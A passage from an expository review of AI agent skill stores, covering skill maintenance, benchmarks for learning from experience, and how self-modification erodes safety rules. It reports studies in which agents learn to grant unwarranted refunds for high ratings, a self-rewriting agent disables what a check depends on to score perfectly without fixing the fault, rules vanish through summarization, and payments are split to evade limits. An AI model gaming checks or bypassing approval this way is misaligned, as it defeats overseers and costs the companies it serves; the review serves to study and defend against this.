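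The effect on success is less certain than the effect on clutter. The fall in the pass rate is eight of the benchmark's 180 validation tasks, which is less than one standard error if the two runs were independent.

AutoRefine's score also puts rarely used skills at risk of removal. A year-end skill that the agent has retrieved and used twice, succeeding both times, scores about 2.2. A mediocre skill that the agent has retrieved 80 times, used 40 times and succeeded with 24 times scores about 3.3, so the year-end skill would be removed first. A new skill that the agent hasn't used yet scores 0.

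SkillOps is more cautious and removes a little-used skill only if a duplicate exists. It stores each skill with its starting conditions, operation, output, known failures and a check on the output. It uses these records and past runs to rate every skill on use, duplication, fit with connected skills, failure rate and whether it has a check. It can then merge, repair or retire skills, add missing checks, or write an adapter that converts one skill's output into the form another expects. It makes these decisions with fixed rules, so cleaning 2,000 skills takes less than a second. However, it finds duplicates by comparing the skills' exact contents, so it can miss two skills that do the same thing but are worded differently.

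On 185 ALFWorld tasks, SkillOps succeeded 79.5% of the time with maintenance and 71.9% without it, a difference of 14 tasks. Removing its planner had a much larger effect, reducing success to 15.7%. Giving the cleaned store to other agents had smaller effects. An agent that combined keyword search with embeddings gained 2.9 percentage points, one that had a model rank the skills gained 0.5, and one that read the whole library gained nothing.

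Song and colleagues also report that SkillOps led the next-best agent by 31 points with 2,000 skills, but the comparison is unfair because the other agents weren't given the correct task details they had received in the main test. With 200 skills, the best of them scored 70.6% with those details and 51.0% without, while SkillOps's score didn't change. The test also compared each plan with a reference plan instead of carrying it out, and the researchers had deliberately damaged many of the skills in the larger library. The evidence supports regular cleaning, particularly for agents that rely on search, but gives little indication of how much a real company would gain.

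### A maintenance routine

The invoice company's log should record each time the agent loads a skill, whether it uses the skill, the outcome and any later correction. It should count loads and uses separately. AutoRefine has a separate model check whether the agent used an item. The simplified version of AutoRefine in *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) counts every time a skill enters the prompt, so a skill that the agent ignored gets credit when the task succeeds. The company should also run a sample of tasks without the skill for comparison.

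AutoRefine reviews its store after 10, 20, 40 and 80 tasks, doubling the interval between reviews. This suits a benchmark whose rules stay the same, but an agent processing invoices would eventually go from a review at 5,120 invoices to the next at 10,240, and a supplier could change its billing system in between. A monthly review would be safer, with an extra one whenever a skill needs more corrections or a connected system changes.

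Two skills are candidates for merging if they apply in the same situations and should give the same result. AutoRefine uses embeddings to find pairs that are at least 0.85 similar, then has a model check that their purpose, steps and conditions are compatible. AutoSkill, one of the systems tested in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, can merge two skills when a model is only 55% confident that they provide the same capability. That threshold is low for the invoice company, whose rule for suppliers that deduct credits on the invoice would look very similar to its rule for those that don't. A merged version could subtract credits twice. The company should test any merged skill on saved cases from both originals and keep the originals for rollback. If two skills contradict each other, an accountant should decide which is right, because a model may invent a compromise that is wrong for everyone.

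A skill should be removed when the process it describes no longer exists, when another skill covers all its cases, or when tests with and without it show no benefit. The company can first take the skill's description off the agent's list and keep the file in an archive, so an engineer can restore the skill if old errors return.

A skill should not be retired just because it is rarely used. A year-end tax skill that prevents one £5,000 penalty is worth more than a skill that saves 10p on each of 20,000 invoices. The company should compare the tax skill's use with how often it was needed, which may be once a year. Success rate is also a poor guide with so few runs, since a skill that works only half the time would still succeed twice in a row 25% of the time. The company should mark such skills as protected, name a person responsible for each and test them on saved cases every autumn. A calendar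 rule can load the tax skill in the weeks when the accountants need it and keep its description out of the list for the rest of the year.

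## Measuring whether an agent gets better with experience

Maintaining a store is worthwhile only if it improves the agent's work, and one final score can't show that. Suppose the invoice company's agent came with 20 skills from its vendor, learned for six months and now reconciles 77% of invoices correctly. The model might have scored 77% on its first day. The vendor's skills, a run of easy invoices or a larger computing budget could also explain the result.

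The company can separate these explanations by running three copies of the agent with the same model on the same invoices. The scores here are invented.

| Copy | Contents of the store | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Empty store | No skills | 62% |
| Frozen store | The vendor's 20 skills, never changed | 70% |
| Growing store | The 20 skills plus whatever the agent learns | 77% |

The vendor's skills account for 8 of the 15 points, and learning accounts for the other 7. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) makes a similar split for four models. With GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, the starting scaffold added 5.2 points and learning added 10.2 more. With the other three models, learning added 0 to 2 points, too little to distinguish from no effect.

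All three copies need the same computing budget, including the model calls the growing copy uses to write and test skills. The company should also repeat the test with the invoices in different orders, restarting from the original store each time, because an agent that processes split payments before credit notes may write different skills from one that processes credit notes first.

### Forward and backward transfer

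Two measures describe how learning one kind of task affects the others. Forward transfer is the effect on tasks the agent hasn't learned yet, and backward transfer is the effect on tasks it learned earlier. Let a(k, j) be the score on held-out tasks of type j after the agent has learned the first k types, so that a(0, j) is the score before any learning. For n types,

forward transfer = (1/(n − 1)) Σ [a(j − 1, j) − a(0, j)], summed from j = 2 to n,

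backward transfer = (1/(n − 1)) Σ [a(n, j) − a(j, j)], summed from j = 1 to n − 1.

In this invented example, the invoice agent learns three types of invoice, one at a time. After each type, the company freezes a copy of the store and tests that copy on all three types.

| Store | Credit notes | Foreign currency | Split payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| After credit notes | 80 | 46 | 30 |
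| After foreign currency | 74 | 75 | 40 |
| After split payments | 65 | 76 | 70 |

Learning about credit notes raised the foreign-currency score from 40 to 46 before the agent had learned anything about currencies. The split-payment score similarly rose from 30 to 40. Forward transfer is therefore (6 + 10)/2 = 8 points. The credit-note score fell from 80 to 65 after the agent moved on to other skills, and the foreign-currency score rose from 75 to 76. Backward transfer is therefore (−15 + 1)/2 = −7 points. The average score rose from 40 to 70, so a company that looked only at the average would miss the increase in credit-note errors.

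Some of these changes could be noise. With 100 test invoices of each type, a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that even an agent that stored nothing scored lower on 23.6% of repeat tests. The company should therefore calculate the same changes for the frozen copy and subtract them.

### Does a store of expert skills help?

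*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had an empty skill store with agents that had a frozen store of curated skills, on 87 tasks in eight fields, including cybersecurity, finance and office work. It tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold, with three attempts per task in each condition. Curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

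Skills tended to help more when they were fewer and shorter. Tasks with one to three skills gained 18 to 19 points, while tasks with four or more gained 10.1. The longest instructions added only 0.7 points, though only five tasks had them. On 13 tasks the skills lowered the pass rate, sometimes because they called for a complicated method when a simple one would have worked.

A typical user would probably see a smaller gain than 16.6 points. Reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and the chosen skills averaged 10.1 out of 12 on the researchers' quality scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general.

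In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 98 public skills for software work and had a model write ten tasks for each, based on what the skill was meant to teach. Four combinations of agent and model did every task with and without the skill. The average share of checks passed was 76.6% without the skill and 76.9% with it. Four skills improved results by a statistically significant amount, two made them worse, and the other 92 had no detectable effect.

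Testing 98 useless skills at the usual 5% threshold would produce about five significant results by chance, so even these six need confirmation. The largest gain, 17.7 points, has a plausible cause. The skill led the agent to use the software library that the tasks expected, which half of the runs without the skill never added. Ten tasks per skill are too few to detect small effects, so some of the other 92 skills may be slightly useful. The scaffold also mattered, since 40 of the 98 skills raised the same model's score in one of two scaffolds and lowered it in the other.

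### Skills that agents write for themselves

Li and colleagues also tested self-generated skills in three of their combinations. In one session, an agent read the task and wrote skills for it using Anthropic's skill for writing skills, but was told not to solve it. A fresh session then attempted the task with only those skills.

| Agent | No skills | Self-generated skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
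| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Agents therefore scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with self-generated skills than without skills. The drop was smaller in an earlier version of the benchmark, which had 86 tasks. *FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) cites that version as showing no average benefit from self-generated skills.

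Li and colleagues looked for causes in a small sample of trajectories. Some skills contained mistakes stated as fact. One included an instruction to convert a 3D scan from millimetres, which made the calculated mass wrong by a factor of 1,000 (the benchmark's tests later accepted that reading of the units). In Claude Code, writing the skill sometimes used up the session before the agent could do the task. The clearest success came from a skill that listed the exact faults to fix, so it was closer to an answer key than a reusable procedure.

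In 10 of 12 Codex and Gemini trajectories, the agent never opened its skills. An unread skill should do little harm, so this doesn't explain why those two agents scored more than 11 points lower with skills than without. Some of the drop may come from other differences between the runs with skills and those without.

The main objection to using this result as evidence about learning is that the agents had no experience to learn from. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues' *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the agent writes each skill after seeing the task and uses it immediately. It can't correct the skill after a failure or try it on a second task. The result shows that an agent's first draft of a skill is often poor, but not that agents can't improve their skills.

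FinSkillBench also doesn't test whether agents can improve their skills over many episodes. Agents that wrote their own skills had 12 turns to write one to three, reload them and solve an investment task. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.366 without skills, 0.371 with self-generated skills and 0.528 with curated ones. Self-generated skills also doubled median token use, from about 20,000 to 40,000. The curated skills came with working financial tools that the other agents lacked, so better instructions alone don't explain the higher score. Bek and colleagues write that self-generated skills may still be useful if agents keep, test and correct them over many episodes.

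Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, SkillGenBench, tests five methods of writing skills from software repositories or documents. Six models wrote the skills, and a separate model used them on 187 tasks, with three attempts at each. Without skills, that model solved 13.8% of the repository tasks and 23.4% of the document tasks. It averaged 14.4% and 25.0% with the best method, and 12.2% and 21.9% with a simple prompt. Each overall score has a margin of error of about five points, so these results don't show a clear benefit or harm.

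Studies in which agents revise their skills have more encouraging results. SkillGrad, for example, turned a harmful first draft into a helpful skill, but it learned from training tasks with scored results, which the agents in SkillsBench didn't have. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that every method it tested on 20 tasks beat having no skills, even writing a skill in one attempt. But no method was best for all tasks and models, and using a stronger model to write the skills didn't reliably help. The gains came mainly on tasks with a clear, repeatable workflow.

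The choice of tasks can make skill revision look more effective than it is. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) includes a test on 70 software tasks from SWE-Skills-Bench, which an earlier team had selected because agents did badly on them both without skills and with self-generated ones. Scores on tasks selected this way tend to rise on a second run by chance alone, so a study that uses them should rerun the starting skill alongside the revised one. Gains on these tasks also shouldn't be compared directly with results on all 87 SkillsBench tasks.

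### Learning across related tasks

*SkillFlow* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can build up skills as they work. Its benchmark has 166 tasks in 20 families, such as a set of spreadsheet jobs that follow the same steps with different data. The agent starts each family with no stored skills and works from the easiest task to the hardest. After each task, it receives a description of what was missing or wrong and can add, revise or delete skills. The table gives results for five of the 11 models tested.

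| Model | Tasks completed without learning | Tasks completed with learning | Tasks on which it used a stored skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.65% | 71.08% | 45.78% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 28.31% | 34.94% | 32.53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.63% | 56.63% | 53.01% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55.42% | 56.02% | 66.87% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 52.41% | 46.39% | 84.94% |

Six of the 11 models improved, one stayed the same and four got worse, for an average gain of 1.8 points. How often a model used skills was a poor predictor of how much they helped. Kimi K2.5 used a stored skill on two thirds of the tasks but completed only one more task than before, and GPT-5.3 Codex, which used skills more than any other model, completed ten fewer.

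Zhao and colleagues found that stronger models tend to combine their lessons into one stable workflow, while weaker ones accumulate fragments. Opus 4.6 ended with about one skill per family and Qwen-Coder-Next with more than five. Having few skills isn't enough by itself, though, since GPT-5.3 Codex also ended with about one per family.

Opus 4.6 completed 14 more tasks with learning, the largest gain in the study. If the two sets of attempts were independent, that gain would be only about 1.6 standard errors, so the result needs repeating. The conditions were also favourable, because each agent received detailed feedback and never had to search a store containing skills from other families. A larger library would make it harder to select the right skill. None of the benchmark's measures involve retesting earlier tasks, so they can't show backward transfer.

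### From task streams to checkpoints

Researchers began testing agents on sequences of tasks before the SKILL.md format existed. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2024), in *StreamBench*, gave language models a continuous stream of inputs and feedback to see whether they improved. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *LifelongAgentBench*, found that adding past experience to the context helped only a little, because much of it was irrelevant and it used up the limited space there. They got better results with group self-consistency.

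More recent benchmarks vary the stream of tasks and track results as the agent works through it. *AgentStream* (2026) compares five learning methods with three models on several streams. No method was best in every case, and stronger models did not consistently benefit more from learning.

In *SEAGym*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) separately record an agent's costs and its results on training tasks, validation tasks, held-out tasks and repeats of old tasks. They find that frequent updates may not improve held-out results, and that a useful version of an agent may get much worse after later updates, in which case testing only the final version would miss the better one.

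*PAST-Bench* (2026) tests personal assistants, which have to remember preferences and routines between sessions. It pairs its 204 tasks with control runs in which the agent retains no experience. Across seven models and four agent frameworks, retained experience helped, but unevenly. Even among agents with the same overall gain, some showed stronger evidence than others that the gain came from using experience as intended. For example, an assistant might book the right seat because it remembered the user's preference or because it guessed correctly.

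Lin and colleagues test for this directly by switching off an agent's store. Their benchmark, EvoPathBench, uses simulated trading based partly on real market data. An agent goes through five learning episodes, and the researchers freeze and test a copy of its store before the first episode and after each one. They compare the agent's score using each copy with the score of an agent that stores nothing, and with the same agent's score when it can't access its store. The table gives the score differences for four methods.

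| Method | Lead on similar markets | Lead under changed conditions | Effect of access to the store | Change after unrelated learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillBoost | +1.597 | +0.537 | +1.238 | +0.863 |
| Trace2Skill | +0.822 | +0.293 | +0.450 | +0.327 |
| SkillOpt | +0.763 | −0.273 | −0.032 | −0.721 |
| SkillGrad | +0.555 | −0.383 | +0.005 | +0.235 |

All four methods helped in markets like those the agent had learned from, but SkillOpt and SkillGrad did worse than no learning when conditions changed. Switching off these two methods' stores barely changed their held-out scores, so there is little evidence that the stored content caused their gains. SkillBoost did best, although Lin and colleagues also developed it. Its overall gain was 46% larger than SkillOpt's, but it used 2.4 times as many extra tokens.

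The last column shows a form of backward transfer, measured after three episodes in other kinds of market. An average can hide rare but serious losses. SkillOpt's score fell on 20.8% of the repeat tests, slightly less often than the score of the agent that stored nothing, but when it fell, the average loss was 5.6, compared with 3.1 for the other agent.

Another test reverses a rule after the agent has learned it, as the paper supplier did when it changed its billing system. No method had adapted by a statistically significant amount after two episodes under the new rule. Lin and colleagues also found that giving an agent four candidate updates instead of one produced better candidates but widened the gap between the best candidate and the one the agent kept. The selection noise covered earlier makes this gap hard to close.

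### A minimum report

Any claim that an agent improves with experience should come with at least five results. The table illustrates them with invented figures for the invoice agent. A full report would also name the model and give the number of runs and task orders.

| Result | Example |
|---|---|
| Learning curve | After 0, 500, 1,000 and 1,500 invoices, the growing copy scores 70%, 76%, 79% and 77%, and the frozen copy 70%, 71%, 70% and 70% |
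| Held-out result | On 200 invoices from new suppliers, the growing copy scores 74% and the frozen copy 69% |
| Regressions | On those 200 invoices, only the growing copy gets 21 right and only the frozen copy gets 11 right |
| Store size | The store grows from 20 skills to 140, of which the agent used 45 in the last month |
| Cost | Learning and testing cost £900, and each invoice now costs 3p more to process |

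The curve suggests most of the learning happened in the first 1,000 invoices, so the company should keep that version of the store and retest it on fresh invoices. The gain on new suppliers is five points instead of seven, which suggests some lessons apply only to familiar suppliers. That gain is uncertain, because chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 21 to 11 in 11% of cases. The store may also need pruning, since 95 skills went unused in the last month.

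That uncertainty greatly affects how many invoices the company must process to recover its £900. If an error costs £2 to correct, a gain of five percentage points saves 10p per invoice, or 7p after the extra processing cost, and the company would recover the money after about 12,900 invoices. If the true gain is only two points, the net saving is 1p per invoice and it would take 90,000 invoices.

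## Whether safety constraints survive self-modification

An agent can do well on all five of these results after it has stopped following a safety rule. Suppose a company's expense agent must ask a manager before paying any claim above £500, and 2% of claims exceed that limit. A test set of 200 claims then contains about four that need approval. If the agent stopped asking, its score would fall by at most two percentage points, and it might rise if the score counts completed payments.

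### Where a constraint can live

The company could put this rule in several places, and a self-edit can weaken it differently in each.

| Place | Expense agent's version | How a self-edit can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | The model tends to refuse obvious fraud | Further training can erode the habit, and new text in the context can outweigh it |
| Prompt | "Ask a manager before paying above £500" | A rewrite can delete the line, or newer instructions can outweigh it |
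| Skill file | The payment skill includes the same step | An edit can delete the step, or the agent can write a second payment skill without it |
| Tool code | The payment function stops above £500 and requests approval | An edit can make the check optional, or a new tool can bypass the function |
| Permissions outside the agent | The bank rejects payments above £500 without a manager's code | No self-edit changes the limit, but the agent can split a £900 claim into two payments |

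A deleted safety rule is fairly easy to find by comparing the old and new text. A diluted rule is harder to spot because it is still there, among newer instructions that favour speed or completeness. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan et al., 2026) describes agents whose new "always" rules took priority over the safety instructions at the top of the same file. A new skill that never mentions the constraint may be the hardest to catch, since every sentence in it can be correct. One agent in the same study wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default.

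### Four routes to a less safe agent

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) tests agents that change their model, memory, tools or workflow. It studies changes to the model using three systems that train on tasks they generate. In Absolute-Zero, one model both invents and solves coding problems. AgentGen creates practice environments and planning tasks, and SEAgent practises computer use on increasingly difficult tasks.

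Every Absolute-Zero and AgentGen model that Shao and colleagues tested gave fewer safe responses after training. When they ran Absolute-Zero themselves for 200 steps, safety declined gradually. SEAgent initially refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but stopped doing both after training. A short round of safety training raised one Absolute-Zero model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before Absolute-Zero training.

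The researchers tested memory with two agents. SE-Agent, a coding agent unrelated to SEAgent, derived strategies from three rounds of software repair. AgentNet stores past successes and failures, and the researchers filled its memory by hand for 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. They tested workflow by running 20 rounds of AFlow's search on HumanEval programming problems. The last column of the table gives results after they added a warning to the prompt.

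| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE-Agent's memory | Refused requests for malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| SE-Agent's memory | Fulfilled such requests | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| AgentNet's memory | Acted against the user's or company's interests | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| AFlow's workflow | Refused requests for malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
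| AFlow's workflow | Fulfilled such requests | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The memory warning was an instruction to the agent to treat past experience as reference material and make its own decisions. The workflow warning was an instruction to consider safety in the step that combines answers. Both improved safety, but neither restored it to its original level. AFlow's final workflow had no obviously harmful step. It generated three programs and tended to choose the most detailed one, which for a malicious request can also be the most harmful.

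To test how safely agents write and reuse tools, Shao and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of tasks, each based on a known type of security flaw. In the first task the agent could write a tool, such as one for unpacking an archive. In the second it could reuse the tool on a file that an attacker might have altered. Averaged over eight models, agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks, ranging from 56% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% with GPT-4o. About half of these failures came from a flaw in the tool, and the rest from using a sound tool without a necessary check. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer data, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which can identify patients.

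These tool results have no earlier baseline, so they show that agents often write insecure tools when a task invites a particular flaw, but not that the agents became less careful. Shao and colleagues recommend scanning each new tool for flaws and having a model check it again when it is reused, but they did not test this. They also tried warning models about outside code with hidden malicious parts, a risk the next section covers, and the warning raised one model's rejection rate from 7.3% to 69.0%.

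### Learning to serve the score

In another AgentNet experiment, a customer service agent handled 100 simulated requests and stored the rating it received for each. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. After that, it favoured refunds whatever the customer had asked for.

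The customer gave the rating and benefited from the refund, but the company paid for it. The agent's memory contained the rating but not the cost, so refunds looked like good service. The expense agent could learn to skip approval in the same way. If employees rate it highly when it pays at once and poorly when it waits for a manager, its memory will link asking for approval with low ratings, even though it contains no instruction to break the rule.

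The 71.8% average probably overstates how often this would happen in practice. In the hand-written customer service cases, the prompt defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90 and listed how often each action had achieved it, which pushed the agent strongly towards the score. One long run, tested with ten requests at a time, is also too little evidence to show how suddenly such changes usually occur.

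An agent that edits its own code can also interfere with the checks on its behavior. In a side experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-rewriting coding agent, to try to stop an agent from claiming it had run tools when it hadn't. One version got a perfect score without fixing the fault, by disabling something the check relied on to detect false claims. The researchers traced the score to that edit using the archive, which held each version's code and ancestry. Protecting the check's own code would not have been enough, because the agent could still alter the evidence the check used.

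### Is self-modification to blame?

Learning adds text to an agent's context, and long contexts can change a model's behaviour whatever they contain. SE-Agent's "before" prompt was one short line, while its "after" prompt also held strategies and memories, so that comparison can't separate the effect of length from the effect of what the agent learned. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled for length in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They gave agents lessons from harmless tasks only, then tested them on harmful requests. In the control, they replaced the lessons with extra system instructions of the same length. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the agents carried out, averaged across five models.

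| Test | Before learning | With lessons | With extra instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web tasks (BrowserART) | 41.2% | 53.4% | 42.6% |
| Household tasks (SafeAgentBench) | 23.3% | 29.9% | 22.7% |

The content of the lessons therefore mattered, not just their length. Most lessons explain how to get something done, and few explain when to stop. Retrieving more lessons at once made agents less safe, and their safety did not recover in runs of more than 800 steps. When agents also stored lessons from refusing harmful tasks, they became safer but refused more harmless requests.

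Part of the decline in safety reflects greater competence. On the household tasks, between 18% and 39% of the newly unsafe cases, depending on the model, occurred mainly because a lesson had fixed the agent's output format, so it could complete a task that formatting errors had previously blocked. The control also doesn't show that self-written lessons are worse than equally practical advice from a person.

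*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports that when models from three families updated their own weights over 500 steps of self-evolution, their refusal rates fell from 96–99% to about 70–75%, with most of the loss in the first 200 steps. But Das and colleagues cite earlier research in which ordinary finetuning on harmless data also weakened safety. Without a comparison model trained for as long on ordinary data, it isn't clear how much of the fall comes from the models choosing their own training.

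An agent's tasks can also become riskier over time. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) found that unsafe behaviour in an email test rose in agents both with and without memory, because the incoming emails had changed. It therefore tested frozen copies of the memory on a fixed set of tasks.

*SEABench* pairs each learning agent with an identical one that can't update itself. In its 48 task sequences, none of which involves an attacker, an assistant works with a fictional person's email, calendar, finances and health records. Each of three models (Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna) had permission to change its instructions, memory procedures, or tools and skills.

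Learning agents failed 43.9% of the selected safety tests, while the paired agents that did not learn failed none. These figures do not estimate how often failures occur, because the researchers had searched for tests that only the learning agent would fail. Across all 3,435 test versions they tried, the learning agents failed 1,105 times (32.2%) and the non-learning agents 833 times (24.3%). Even that gap may be too large, because the search kept revising tests to make the learning agent fail. In the selected tests, learning also raised task completion from 35.7% to 47.2%, and changes to tools and skills led to the most safety failures.

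Safety held better in some experiments. *Practice Makes Unsafe* tested 21 combinations of agent and learning method on alternating blocks of harmful and harmless tasks, then started a new session with three harmless tasks, carrying over only the skill library. All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, but six caused no harm in the new session. According to the main judge, the learning method SkillOpt caused none there with any of the four agents. One of these agents never retrieved its unsafe skills, which is why it caused no harm, so a different retrieval method might have given a worse result.

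When the researchers replaced the harmful tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmless experience reduces safety, because they measured agents' willingness to carry out harmful requests, while this study measured harm during ordinary work.

### An expense limit after four summaries

A rule can also disappear without anyone deciding to change it. Long-running agents periodically replace older text with a summary, and the expense agent's rule might shrink like this:

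| Version | What remains of the rule | What happens to a £900 claim |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Ask a manager before paying any claim above £500, even in instalments | The agent asks |
| First summary | Ask a manager before paying above £500 | The agent asks, or makes two payments of £450 |
| Second summary | Large claims need approval | The agent may not count £900 as large |
| Third summary | Follow the approval process | The agent has no limit to apply |
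| Fourth summary | Nothing | The agent pays |

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether seven models still followed nine rules after summarization. No model broke a rule that was fully visible. After one summary, the models broke the rules in 30% of trials on average. The violation rate for a rule against purchases above $100 rose by 43 percentage points. In a test of repeated summaries, the violation rate rose from 0% to 78% after four summaries.

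Agents broke rules after summarising mostly because the summary left the rules out. They broke a rule 38% of the time when the summary omitted it and never when the summary kept it. The violation rate also depended on which model wrote the summary. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of trials when it worked from its own summaries and 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. In the main test, the violation rate after summarising was 0% for GLM-5.1 and 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

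Company-specific rules are the most vulnerable, because models learn widely shared norms in training but not one company's spending limit. Violations rose by 50 points for company-specific rules and by 6 for norms such as not revealing a customer's social security number. The increase also depended on where the rule was placed. Violations did not rise when the rule was in the system message, which the scaffold preserved, but they rose by 50 points when it was a user's standing instruction and by 45 when it was in memory.

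The company's safeguards would catch the loss at different points:

- An automatic comparison with a protected copy of the rule detects the first summary, which dropped the words about instalments.
- A test with a £900 claim probably detects the second or third. It detects the first only if the test also counts split payments.
- The bank's limit blocks a single £900 payment at every stage, but allows two payments of £450 unless it also tracks the total for each claim.
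- The usual accuracy test may miss all four, since so few claims exceed the limit.

A second model could also read the agent's reasoning before it acts. Das and colleagues' version stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of failures that came from changed instructions or memory but only 55% of those from tools and skills, where the reasoning can look normal even though the code is harmful. This method also requires access to the agent's reasoning, which was encrypted in Grok's case.

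Preventing the loss is simpler than detecting it. Chen had the scaffold keep the rule outside the summarised text and reinsert it word for word after each summary. This took about 47 tokens and eliminated violations in all seven models. The agents completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule stayed in the full context. But a fake message in the operator's name still led agents to break the protected rule in 17% of trials, so the bank's limit remains necessary.

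### What oversight costs in lost adaptation

The strongest protection is to keep some files where the agent can't write to them. For the expense agent, these would include the approval rule, the safety tests, the scorer and the logs the scorer uses. But the agent then can't correct an outdated rule. Suppose the company should have raised its limit to £750, and 100 claims a month fall between the old and new limits. At five minutes each, managers would spend more than eight hours a month on needless approvals until someone changed the file. A locked file also doesn't stop the agent from writing a new skill that ignores it, so the company still has to test new skills.

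Running safety tests before every admission addresses that problem, but a test long enough to catch occasional failures will also reject some good edits. If an edit makes the agent skip approval 10% of the time, a test with 29 over-limit claims has a 95% chance of exposing it. If the checker wrongly reports a violation in 1% of trials, the same test would reject a harmless edit 25% of the time. The company can recover many of these edits by having a person review the failures.

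*Practice Makes Unsafe* measures this cost in SafeEvolve, the defence it proposes. A model checks each new skill and can delete or narrow the unsafe parts. SafeEvolve also ranks skills by usefulness and risk when the agent retrieves them, and it retires skills linked to harm. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, accepts a repaired skill only if the agent can still do a set of harmless tasks with it. A "usefulness only" version has the same controls but no safety information.

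| Version | Harm in the new session | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Usefulness only | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve reduced useful work by 12.7 points, and SafeEvolve-UP recovered most of that loss. The usefulness-only version completed far more tasks and still removed more than half the harm, so ordinary maintenance may provide much of the safety benefit. Each figure covers 150 tasks, and the harm counts for SafeEvolve and SafeEvolve-UP differ by only two tasks. A company might accept the loss of useful work in an agent that makes payments but not in one that drafts internal notes.

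Human approval makes the most sense for edits that change the agent's authority, meaning what it may pay, read, send or delete, and whose permission it needs. In their deployment checklist, Shao and colleagues recommend that a person review any attempt to change an agent's basic goals or safety constraints. However, waiting for approval delays useful edits. If managers take two days to approve a better way of paying urgent travel claims, employees wait two days to benefit from it.

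The company also has to recognise which edits change authority. The tool that hid sensitive details only on request changed what other people could see, but its description might have mentioned only formatting. Classifying edits by what the edited code can do is safer than relying on their descriptions. A person would review any edit to a skill or tool that can make payments, change payment amounts or send data outside the company. Other edits would need only the automatic tests.

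## Sharing skills between models, users and marketplaces

A company that reviews its own agent's edits can trace each one to the tasks that led to it. But when it takes a skill from a stranger, or moves one of its own to a new model, it has to find out again whether the skill works and is safe.

### What has to match

Suppose the invoice company gives its credit-note skill to a furniture importer. The skill could fail there for several reasons.

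| What must match | What could go wrong at the importer |
|---|---|
| Tools | The script calls accounting software that the importer doesn't use |
| File layout | The skill looks for credit notes in a folder that doesn't exist |
| Permissions | The agent can read invoices but not the mailbox where credit notes arrive |
| Model ability | A smaller model skips the check that a note cites the invoice number |
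| Task | The importer's suppliers already deduct credits on the invoice, so the skill subtracts them twice |

A missing tool or folder usually produces an error message, but a weaker model or a different billing practice can produce a wrong total without one. Whoever imports the skill would need a test to find that problem.

### Good writers and good users of skills

*From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a skill's value depends on the model that writes it and the model that uses it. Six models attempted training tasks in five fields. All but Qwen3.5-9B, which couldn't reliably follow the format for writing skills, then wrote skills from each model's trajectories. Each of the six models used the skills written from its own trajectories on held-out tasks. The skills raised scores in 75% of the 150 combinations of writer, user and field,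 and lowered them in 25%, which is negative transfer. The average gain was about 2.3 percentage points.

| Field | Average change in points | Combinations with a lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | +0.5 | 14 of 30 |
| Spreadsheets | +3.6 | 4 of 30 |
| Software faults | +2.1 | 4 of 30 |
| Web search questions | +2.3 | 10 of 30 |
| Calling tools | +2.9 | 5 of 30 |

Many of the individual changes are only a point or two, so some of the gains and losses are probably noise.

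Doing a task well did not make a model good at writing skills for it. GPT-5.4 had the highest spreadsheet score without a skill, but the spreadsheet skills it wrote added only 1.7 points on average, the least of the five writers. The much smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the best ones, which added 5.9 points. GPT-5.4 did gain more from using spreadsheet skills than any other model, at 9.7 points. Skills written only from failed trajectories did worst, and the best mix of successes and failures varied by field.

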